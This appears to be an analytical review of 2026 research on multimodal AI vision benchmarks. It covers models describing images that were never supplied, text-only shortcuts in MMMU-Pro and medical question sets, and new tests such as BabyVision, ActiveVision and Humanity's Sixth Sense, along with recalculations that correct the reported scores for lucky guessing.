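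With the pictures removed, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, producing what the researchers called mirages. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. Given the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. When the researchers added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

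GPT-5 graded the answers and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rule is loose, since it would also count a confident answer from general knowledge, but the published examples do describe images in detail. The models produced mirages less often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that businesses use, but adding a line that mentioned one attachment brought the mirages back.

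In a related test, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray and a photo of a mole, without supplying any images. Overall, the model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal results or refused to answer. If an upload fails without warning, a user could receive a frightening diagnosis based on no image.

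### How much of the score remains without the images

Asadi and colleagues gave four models six established benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70% to 80% of their accuracy with them. By benchmark, the figure ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the high end.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. In the main test, the researchers left the image out without saying so. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. It did better without the warning in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and worse in five. The researchers infer that a model answering as if it had the image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the warning might also have made the model more cautious in general, and this test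 used only one model. Benchmark builders who tell models to guess will miss some questions that the models can answer without the picture.

To test how well a model could score using such patterns alone, the team trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the benchmark's public practice questions, with the X-rays removed. On a private set of test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

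The model outscored radiologists on ReXVQA without ever seeing an X-ray, because it had learned how the questions are written and which answers tend to be right. Neither the radiologists nor the general-purpose models had practised this on that scale. The result is strong evidence against using ReXVQA scores as a measure of skill in radiology, but it does not show that the multimodal models ignored the X-rays.

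### Correcting for lucky guesses

The 70% to 80% figure understates how much the pictures matter because it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so a model that scores 75% with images and only guesses without them still keeps two-thirds of its score.

A standard correction for lucky guesses assumes that a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, where its chance of being right is c. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c)/(1 − c). The corrected figures below apply this formula to the published MMMU-Pro scores. These figures and the other estimates in the rest of this discussion of luck are new calculations that do not appear in the Stanford paper.

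GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%. With four options, c is 25%.

| Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Without, corrected | With, corrected | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 30.6% | 68.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 32.8% | 57.3% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 26.2% | 74.7% | 35% |

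Asadi and colleagues also report that, in every case they tested, models scored more points without images than they gained when the images were added. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 48 points on MMMU-Pro without images and gained 28 more with them. After the correction, the gain from images was larger, at 37 points compared with 31 from the text alone. The same reversal occurred for Gemini 3 Pro but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

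Some of the study's own counts contradict the claim even without a correction. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% correctly without the images (335 of 1,042) and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, it scored 38% without images and 40 points higher with them.

The correction is only approximate. A model that can rule out two options will guess better than one time in four, and the formula counts this as knowledge. Refusals have the opposite effect. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of questions without images, compared with 10.3% with them. A model that often refuses can therefore score poorly without images even when the text is enough to find the answer.

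### Which version of MMMU-Pro the Stanford team used

The Stanford paper says it used the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, but its scores with images look too low for that version. On four options, Vals AI measured 83.2% for GPT-5.1, 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81.3% for an early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Stanford scores are 6 to 13 points lower. The paper also refers to models' "reported original accuracies", so these scores may come from another source, and they probably came from a harder version.

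If so, the comparison mixes two exams, one with images and ten options, the other with no images and four options. With Vals AI's figures for the image scores, the corrected share that GPT-5.1 keeps without images falls from 45% to 39%. If both runs used ten options, the share would be 56%. Under any of these assumptions, the text alone accounts for a large part of the model's score, but less than the 70% to 80% average suggests.

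### What happened when the researchers removed the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It runs each model without images, deletes every question that any model answers correctly, and then tests the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
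|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean deletes a question if even one of three models guesses the answer, so its results do not show that three-quarters of these questions can be answered without a picture. *DatBench* gives the probability that at least one of M random guessers picks the right answer from N options as 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴹ. For three guessers, this is 58% with four options and 49% with the five options used in the two medical sets. B-Clean would therefore delete more than half of MMMU-Pro even if the text contained no clues to the answers.

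We can estimate how many questions B-Clean removed only because of lucky guesses. Let u be the share of questions whose text gives the answer to at least one of the three models. If the models guess independently on the rest, at least one of them will be right on 57.8% of those, so u + (1 − u) × 57.8% must equal the 75.3% that B-Clean removed. This makes u about 41% of all questions, which leaves about 34% removed by luck.

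However, models do not guess independently. When two of the models Degtiarev and colleagues tested were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to about 26%. If all three models always made the same guess, lucky guesses would remove only a quarter of the remaining questions, and u would be 67%. The true value of u for MMMU-Pro is probably between 41% and 67%. The same calculation gives 50% to 68% for MedXpertQA-MM and 55% to 71% for MicroVQA.

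Degtiarev and colleagues had already corrected for luck on another benchmark, MMStar, whose creators chose questions that need their images. On 20.2% of its questions, three fairly weak models did no better with the image than without it. Random shuffling produced 17.0%, so chance could account for all but about three percentage points.

Scores may drop after B-Clean partly because of which questions it removes. Deleting questions that the model guessed correctly removes easy and hard ones alike, but deleting those it could answer from general knowledge leaves a harder set. The model also got every remaining question wrong without the image, so it will get a question wrong again unless seeing the image changes its answer. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Still, scores this low suggest that the microscope images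 seldom led the models to the right answer on these questions.

On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, none of the three models could answer the 428 remaining questions without the pictures, yet with the pictures they got 67% to 73% right. They must have been getting useful information from the images.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged score on MMMU-Pro is odd, because the filter had removed all 858 questions found to be answerable without images. A mismatch between versions would explain it. If Vals AI's four-option scores are the right baseline, all three models' scores fell by 13 to 16 points.

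The study also found that the models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they finished only one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, a gap that could be due to chance. Rankings barely changed in a larger comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who scored 27 models before and after removing questions that were faulty, too easy or answerable from text. Average scores fell by 20 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. An inflated benchmark can therefore still show which model is better, even though its scores overstate how well models use images.

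Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They say that their explanation of how mirages arise is an inference, and that B-Clean can compare only the models used in the filtering.

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, argues from the study that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or civil engineer, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. The study cannot support this, because it tested how models behave when an image is missing and how much the wording of exam questions reveals. Whether a model can do an architect's work depends on how it performs when it is given the drawings.

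### Two possible causes of mirages

A model that can answer a question without the image might also be relying on the text when the image is there, and its answer alone won't show whether it is. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this reliance inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers ran each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer with the image as mirage-like. If its answer without the image stated that no image was visible, they labelled the answer with the image as normal. They trained probes, simple classifiers, to predict the label from the numbers inside the model as it works. To stop the probes from learning only which topics produce mirages, they paired two wordings of the same question about the same image, one that led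 to a mirage-like answer and one that led to a normal answer.

On these pairs, the basic probes were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. The models' internal states therefore contain some information about whether an answer is mirage-like, but not enough to detect such answers reliably. A stronger kind of probe, which compared the model's internal states with and without the image, reached 97% in the best case. That result is less impressive than it sounds because the labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image.

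Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model can answer from the wording of the question alone. In other cases the wording gives little help, and the model forms an internal representation of a nonexistent picture and answers from that. Their main evidence is that GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions that produced mirages on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions, as needing the image, compared with only 58% on MMMU-Pro. The probes also worked better on VQA-RAD, as one might expect if one cause dominated there.

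The researchers call this a hypothesis because they did not alter the models' internal states to see whether the answers changed. If they are right, rewriting exam questions would fix only the first problem, and the second would require changes to the models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tries this by training models to refuse when the image is blank or wrong. Most of the remaining mirages occurred when the wrong image was hard to tell from the right one. An X-ray of a different patient could be such a case, and it is a more realistic office mistake than a blank file.

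### A test without questions to exploit

Asking for a description instead of an answer also removes the clues in the wording. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins, Tsinghua and the AI company StepFun, took this approach in *PerceptionRubrics*. They had models describe 1,038 detailed images, such as screenshots, documents and charts. A language model checks each description against about ten specific facts. Around four of these are essential, and a description that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the remaining facts it gets right.

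GPT-5.5, which scored 88.3% on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro, got 55.2% here. The best result was 70.1%, from ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. Much of the difference comes from the strict scoring. If a model got each fact right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four essential facts right on only 66% of images. But one wrong figure can ruin the work of someone copying figures from a chart into a report, and an average over individual facts would hide such errors.

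Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8, wrote the benchmark's reference descriptions, and people only checked them. The researchers discarded any image on which the three models could not agree. This probably removed some of the hardest images, and it may favour models related to those three. Gemini and Seed models got the four highest scores.

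## Visual tasks that people find easy: BabyVision, ActiveVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense

A model can use knowledge to do well on exam questions without seeing much. Other researchers have built tests from pictures that require almost no knowledge. In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* asked models questions such as whether two circles overlap. Zhang and colleagues say these questions are so simple that a sighted person never misses them. In 2025, Berman and Deng's *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (a VLM, or vision-language model, is another name for a multimodal model) tested models on tasks that require evidence from distant parts of an image, such as following a line or comparing two pictures. Leading models barely beat guessing on some of them.

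Three tests from 2026 extended this work. On each of them, the best models tested at launch scored far below people.

### BabyVision: puzzles made for children

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. They threw out pictures that contained much text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a puzzle only if two reviewers agreed on the answer. The puzzles fall into four categories, and the table shows one type from each.

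| Category | One type of puzzle | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | Find the identical figures | 14.7% | 8.8% | 80% |
| Visual tracking | Follow lines through a tangle | 13.2% | 31.6% | 89.5% |
| Spatial perception | Count the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones | 20.5% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Visual pattern recognition | Work out the rule behind a series | 67.9% | 67.9% | 100% |
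| All 388 puzzles | | 49.7% | 34.4% | 94.1% |

Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. The model scores are averages of three runs at the highest effort setting. Each type has only about 18 puzzles, so the scores for single types are rough, but luck cannot explain the overall gap. Claude Opus 4.5 did even worse, at 14.2%, though a comparison table from Alibaba Cloud lists it at 70.6% on MMMU-Pro.

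One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a blue, yellow or green bin. The task is to match each item to its bin by following the lines, regardless of how people usually sort rubbish. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow one and the apple core's to the green one.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the cup's line curved down the left side, ran along the bottom and went up to the green bin. It then traced the apple core to the blue bin and assigned the newspaper to the remaining bin. Its answer swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Misreading a single crossing could cause this mistake, because a solver that turns where two lines cross, instead of going straight, will swap their endpoints.

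Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points, or four puzzles, below the six-year-olds. It outscored the three-year-olds on average, so the researchers exaggerate when they write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

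### Does the detail get lost in words?

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language cannot express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, the solver has to choose the piece that fits a gap in a structure made of hexagons. A person would compare the outlines, but Gemini 3 Pro described one option as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", compared these descriptions and chose the wrong piece.

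The written steps in this example leave out detail that the puzzle depends on, but the model can still use the image's visual tokens while it writes. The encoder might instead lose the detail when it compresses the image, or the model might have the detail but never have learned to use it.

In one of the paper's experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on visual tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that tracking did not improve because it is the hardest skill to put into words. The result fits their theory, but a single training run on one small model is weak evidence.

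The second experiment counts somewhat against the theory. BabyVision adapted 280 of its puzzles for image generators, which could answer by drawing on the picture. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should help most with tracing a path. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right overall, but all three generators scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. This does not refute the theory, because image generators differ from language models in other ways too.

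### Seven months later

Chen and colleagues thought progress might require new designs that keep visual information available throughout the reasoning. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported in a model card (a technical summary) that Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision without code, compared with 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size. Qwen3.8-27B still consists of a visual encoder attached to a language model, so this gain did not require a new design of that kind. Training on similar puzzles may account for part of it, since Chen and colleagues had published their questions and their method of collecting them, and had themselves raised a model's score with such training.

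Models score higher when they can run code. The Chinese company Moonshot published a table of benchmark scores with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In that table, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision with Python, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. The adults scored 94.1%, which is 3.6 points more than the best of these models.

These scores don't measure the same ability as the ones from January, because some scripts replace vision. If a script only enlarges part of a picture, the model still has to interpret it. But a script can solve a maze by colouring every pixel that connects to the entrance and checking which exit the colour reaches, so the model never has to follow the path itself.

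Qwen's model card reports results with and without "CI", presumably a code interpreter, and the comparison shows how much skilful use of code can matter.

| Model | Without code | With code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | 19.9 points |

The two models scored almost the same without code but 15 points apart with it. A score with code therefore reflects both vision and skill at choosing, writing and checking a program. It is a useful guide only if the programs also work on the user's own pictures, and ActiveVision shows that they may not.

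### ActiveVision: why one look is not enough

Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision around the way people move their eyes. Someone following a rope through a tangle looks at a crossing, decides which strand continues, and moves on to the next crossing. The benchmark's 17 tasks require this repeated looking. Some involve scanning a whole picture, for instance to count separate patches of grassland, others following a path, such as a chain of arrows, and the rest comparing details in different places, for instance between two nearly identical outlines.

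A program places objects at random positions, invents new shapes and draws paths as random curves to keep models from working from a single description of the picture. Even 20 scattered dots have 190 distances between pairs, far more than a sentence or two could convey. An image generator then repaints each drawing as a realistic scene, for example by turning loops into ropes on driftwood.

Repainting could accidentally change the right answer by merging two ropes or erasing a patch. This probably happened rarely, since three people working independently on the repainted pictures matched the answer key 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6% of the time. They took about 34 seconds per question.

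GPT-5.5, which had the best score without tools, got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Raising its reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, it solved two of the 85 questions with the pictures and two without them, so there is no sign that the pictures helped.

The wrong answers followed patterns. Models counted too few objects, and missed a larger share of them as the number grew. When asked to list the differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest settings missed every real difference, usually answering that there were none.

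On path-following tasks, models usually went wrong in the first step or two. Three of these tasks ask for an ordered list of at least six things along a path. None of the 270 attempts (five pictures per task, with 18 runs across the models) produced a fully correct list. An accumulation of small errors cannot explain this, because a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete a six-step path in about 53% of attempts.

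Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack active observation, meaning the ability to keep returning to a picture to form and test ideas. The results are consistent with that, but they don't rule out a simpler cause. If the encoder blurs two strands at a crossing, a model could return to the same visual tokens many times and still be unable to tell the strands apart. Separating the two causes would require a test that let models zoom in on the pictures but not run code.

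### When the model could write vision code

Zhang and colleagues tested three agents. The Claude Fable 5 agent solved about half the questions by cropping pictures and running code. Kimi's table includes BabyVision results for the three underlying models, so the two tests can be compared with code available in both.

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | ActiveVision, coding agent | ActiveVision, no tools |
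|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 50.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 37.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 24.7% | 2.4% |
| People | 94.1% (16 adults, no code) | | 96.1% (3 people) |

People found the two tests about equally easy, but models did far better on BabyVision than on the other test. The software around the models also differed between the tests, but that alone cannot explain gaps of 40 points or more.

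Code helped most on tasks where a program could replace visual judgement. On comparison tasks, the agents solved between 43% and 66% of the questions, often by cropping and measuring shapes. On path-following tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent solved one of the 25 questions, the Opus 4.8 agent three and the Fable 5 agent ten. No agent solved any of the five questions about counting tangled loops.

Realistic textures caused many of the failures. One question asked for the number of enclosed areas in a network of beads and strands on cobblestones. The agent used a correct formula, strands minus beads plus one, which holds for a connected network without stray crossings. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 10. But the agent's program confused cracks in the stones with parts of the network and found 67 strands and 56 beads, so the agent submitted 12.

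The agents were also slow and expensive. They took 12 to 15 minutes per question on average, about 25 times as long as people, and each question cost $2.74 to $7.63 in computing.

ActiveVision has only five pictures per task, too few to rank the models on any single task, and its scenes are synthetic, though they look realistic. It tests tracing and counting in difficult pictures, so the error rate on a clearly printed wiring diagram could be much lower.

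### Humanity's Sixth Sense: what a picture implies

BabyVision and ActiveVision use questions about things visible in the picture, while *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about things that must be inferred from it, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. Its 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about silent video clips, cover events before or after the scene, physical space, people's intentions and social roles, and patterns or consequences.

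GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models tested, at 53.6%, while 20 people scored 93.1%. The best models from the other two leading American developers were Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 41.6%. Questions about people were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models.

Models answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list of options. Claude Opus 5 grades each answer using the question, a reference answer written by a person and a list of points that a correct answer must include. An answer that misses any point scores zero. About 71% of the questions have only one required point.

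The grader is not given the picture and is instructed to accept the reference answer as correct. So if the reference answer is wrong, the grader marks a correct answer wrong. To check the grading, Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google grade the same answers, and all three graders agreed on 95.2% of them. This shows that answers are compared with the reference answers consistently, but not that the reference answers are right.

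Only 522 of the 3,466 questions written passed three rounds of review, which removed any question without a unanimous answer. This makes the remaining reference answers more trustworthy, but it also raises the human score, because it removes questions that people disagree on.

The pictures matter a great deal here, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% without them and answered just four questions correctly on all three attempts. However, the model was told in this run not to guess if it lacked information. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower without pictures when it knew they were missing, so 6.6% may understate how often the questions can be answered from their text alone. Even so, open-ended questions are much harder to answer correctly by luck than MMMU-Pro's multiple-choice questions.

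### Do the questions have one defensible answer?

Guo and colleagues print 16 questions that OpenAI models failed, along with the reference answers. Some of the answers depend on plain facts about the picture, but other questions could have more than one answer.

| Question, in short | Reference answer | GPT-6 Astra's answer | Is a second answer defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the actors in white touching any other actors? | No | Yes, both are | No, this is a matter of fact |
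| Can anyone with white hair touch the light pole without moving? | No one can | One man can | No, unless the distance is very close |
| Who is paying the least attention to the meeting? | A woman looking down | A man looking at the camera | Yes, since she could be reading or taking notes |
| Whose gaze breaks the group's pattern? | A man looking to the right | Someone looking down at a phone | Yes, if that person is looking at a phone |
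| What caused this pile of debris? | Impossible to tell | Probably an earthquake | Yes, since the question invites a best guess |

A question about a bookshelf is also doubtful. It asks whether two more books would fit in front of a light blue book, before a separator. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the blue book was almost against the separator. The reference answer is yes, if someone first pushes the other books to the left and stands them more upright, but the question does not mention moving any books. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a shorter version that asks only whether two more books would fit on the shelf. Its explanation is instead that they would fit in the existing gaps.

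Another question asks what a robot would need to move by itself. The reference answer is that someone must turn it over, because it is upside down. GPT-6 Sol replied that it needed power and a program. That is also true, but the reply doesn't mention the robot's position, which is the point of the picture.

By this reading, about five of the 16 questions have a second answer that a careful person could defend. That share cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because the researchers selected these questions from the failures, where doubtful questions are more common. The human score gives a better idea of how common they are overall. The 20 testers' answers met the grading points 93.1% of the time, so the testers missed the reference answer on at most about 7% of the questions. Full credit for another 7% would raise GPT-6 Astra's score to about 61%, still more than 30 points below the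 human score.

This estimate assumes that the testers had not worked on similar questions before. Guo and colleagues call them annotators, the same word they use for the people who wrote the questions. If the testers did have such experience, they might have known what kind of answer the writers wanted, for instance that a cause can be impossible to determine. The human score would then overstate what most people can do.

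### Three models with the same wrong answer

Elorian, an AI company, built the benchmark with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Elorian's announcement shows six questions on which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. In one, the models answered that a flag showed the wind blowing from right to left, but the reference answer is towards the camera. In another, they answered that the cage around an engine's shaft would turn with the shaft, although bolts hold the cage to the engine casing.

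Elorian chose these six examples, so they show that models sometimes agree on a wrong answer, but not how often. Asking a second or third model is therefore not always an independent check. One of the six is less clear than the others. The models answered that a traveller in a painting had entered from the "lower-left side", and the reference answer is the bottom edge. A path that starts near the bottom left corner could fit both.

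Both companies may have a commercial interest in evidence that current models do poorly on visual tasks. Scale AI sells data that could help fix the problem, and Elorian's website has a page for models. This possible interest is a reason to examine the questions, which the companies have made public, but not to dismiss the results.

### More looking does not recover depth

Guo and colleagues also tested coding agents on 388 of the questions. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra gained less, from 54.4% to 59.3%, but still scored highest.

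In one example, working as an agent helped Claude Opus 5 identify which team probably won a rugby match shown in a video. In a single attempt, the model chose the team in red and black. As an agent, it extracted frames from the seconds after the final whistle, enlarged them and found players in white raising their arms. It then correctly changed its answer to the white team.

On another question, the extra work led Claude Opus 5 to a wrong answer. A photo showed a light bulb hanging above a bald man, and the question was where the bulb would land if it fell. In all three single attempts, the model had correctly answered that it would land behind him. As an agent, it measured the bulb's position, drew a vertical line down the picture and saw that the line passed through the man's head. It noted that the bulb might be hanging further back, but still concluded that the bulb would hit him. The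 measurement was precise, but it could not show how far away the bulb was because the picture was flat.

A common error was mistaking overlap in a picture for contact or alignment in space. Across the four agents, these errors fell only from 102 to 101, while most other kinds became rarer.

Models also received less of each video than people did. Those that could not take video directly, including GPT-6 Astra, got still frames at up to two per second and at most 500 per clip. Raising the limit from 10 frames to 500 increased GPT-6 Astra's score on the video questions from 33.8% to 51.7%. On still images, where missing frames can't explain the gap, it scored 55.6% and people scored 94.1%.

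### A lasting weakness, or gaps that close?

Each new test has found models failing at something that people find easy. One interpretation is that models have a lasting weakness in vision, which training on a particular kind of puzzle hides but does not fix. The best evidence for this is that models using code scored above 80% on BabyVision but between 25% and 51% on ActiveVision. A person who can trace a line in a children's puzzle can usually trace a rope on driftwood too, but the models' skill carried over only in part.

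The other interpretation is that researchers keep finding separate gaps, which developers then close. The rise from 28.9% to 65.7% between two Qwen models of the same size, without code, supports this. So do the scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which rose from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's Sol models, they rose from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 to 46.6% for GPT-6.1. Guo and colleagues tested all of these models for the benchmark's launch, so the gains are unlikely to come from training on its published questions and suggest that vision is improving more generally.

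ActiveVision shows no such trend when models work without tools. Claude Opus 4.7 solved four of the 85 questions and the newer Opus 4.8 solved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The way researchers choose tasks may also make the weakness look more persistent than it is. A new benchmark attracts little interest if models already do well on it, so researchers look for tasks that models fail. A series of such benchmarks shows that these tasks are still easy to find, but not how often they come up when people work with images in their jobs.

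The evidence best fits a combination of the two interpretations. These models are getting better at vision, and a specific gap can narrow within months, but success on one kind of picture is still weak evidence of success on another that looks just as easy to a person. A BabyVision score of 90% is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will trace a pipe through an engineering drawing, even if the model can run code.

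## Whether wrong answers come from seeing, from expectation or from combining facts

A model may answer a question about a picture wrongly because it misreads the picture, because it gives the answer that such pictures usually call for, or because it fails to combine the facts correctly. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A sharper scan may help a model that misreads small print, but not one that reads all the prices correctly and then picks parts whose total exceeds the budget.

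| Explanation | What wrong answers should look like | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Scattered around the truth, and more common with small or crowded details | A sharper picture, or a correct description in words |
| Expectation | The usual answer, such as two legs for any bird | A subject that has no familiar answer |
| Combining | Answers that break a rule, although the model reports each fact correctly | Written working, or a program that does the combining |

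### Probe questions that test seeing and reasoning separately

Most of the evidence that wrong answers come from misreading the image is from puzzles like those in IQ tests. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) gave such puzzles to a range of models, then asked five of them smaller questions, called probes, about the puzzles they had failed.

One of their puzzles has four panels in a square, with the bottom right one missing. The top left panel shows a large outlined arrow with a small filled square inside. In the top right panel the two shapes have swapped sizes, so a large outlined rectangle holds a small filled arrow. The bottom left panel shows a large filled pentagon holding a small outlined circle. The missing panel should therefore show a large filled circle holding a small outlined pentagon.

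The perceptual probes are questions about the picture, such as which small shape is inside the large one at the top left. For the reasoning probes, the model gets a description of the three panels in words instead of the picture and has to say whether the missing panel would contain a small outlined pentagon. A failure counts as perceptual if the model misses only perceptual probes, as a reasoning failure if it misses only reasoning probes, and as both if it misses both kinds.

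On average, 56% of failures involved perception alone, 43% involved both perception and reasoning, and 1% involved reasoning alone. The published percentages correspond to 55 failures per model, so the reasoning-only category contains three of about 275 failures. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that these models' problem is almost entirely perceptual.

If the labels follow the probes, the models got the reasoning wrong in about 44% of failures, nearly always on puzzles they had also misread, so the 1% figure does not show that they reasoned well. The researchers suggest that most failures in the "both" group began as perception errors that then led to reasoning errors. But misreading a picture cannot cause a mistake on a probe that gives all the facts in words.

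The probes also make perception errors easier to detect than reasoning errors. The example above has six perceptual probes and only two reasoning probes, both yes/no questions that a guess gets right half the time. The models' miss rates on perceptual probes ranged from 31% for colour to 74% for counting. If a model has a 50% chance of missing each perceptual probe, independently of the others, it will miss at least one of six on 98% of puzzles. If one miss is enough to record a perception error, almost every failure will include one.

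A misreading may also be unrelated to the wrong answer, because models misread pictures even when they answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) collected 150 puzzles, tested models on them and checked the written explanations of the best one, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Of its correct answers, 29% contained perception errors. A model can still answer correctly if it miscounts the circles in a puzzle where only their colour matters, or if it rules out the incorrect options for a bad reason. To show that misreading causes failures, researchers would also need to know how often models get the probes wrong on puzzles they solve.

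### Better pictures and correct descriptions

A more direct test is to improve the visual information and see whether the answers improve. *VisRes Bench* (2025) raised the resolution of its puzzles from 512 to 1,024 pixels. Accuracy rose by 11 points on tasks that mainly require perception and by 8 points on tasks that combine several rules. The puzzles required the same reasoning as before, so lost detail caused at least that many of the earlier failures. Models also did better when the puzzles were given as text.

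*Lost in Perception* (2026) replaces the pictures in physics and geometry problems with correct written descriptions and treats any gain in accuracy as the amount lost to poor perception. It also repeats the test of removing the images. On one physics set, adding the picture changed the accuracy of five models by between −0.4 and +3.7 points. Either those questions rarely need their pictures, or the models extracted very little information from them.

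Descriptions have a weakness as a test because the writer chooses which details to mention and may do some of the reasoning in doing so. An October 2026 revision of *VRIQ* tried to avoid this by describing 209 puzzles without hinting at the rule. It also tested whether models could describe the puzzles themselves. The strongest models gave wrong answers to about 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly.

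The 9% to 12% is consistent with the earlier 1%, which is a share of all failures, including the many that involved misreading. The higher figure is a share of only the puzzles that a model had described correctly, so it gives a better idea of how often reasoning fails once the model has the facts.

### A fourth stripe on a three-stripe logo

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things to test whether models answer from expectation. In one example, they showed models a sports shoe with an Adidas-style logo that had four stripes instead of three, and asked how many stripes there were without naming the brand. Models typically answered three.

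The researchers tested five models on seven kinds of altered or unusual pictures, including flags with an extra star and chessboards with a missing piece. Average accuracy was 17% overall and 1% on birds with a third leg. The same models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, although they could have recalled those answers without counting.

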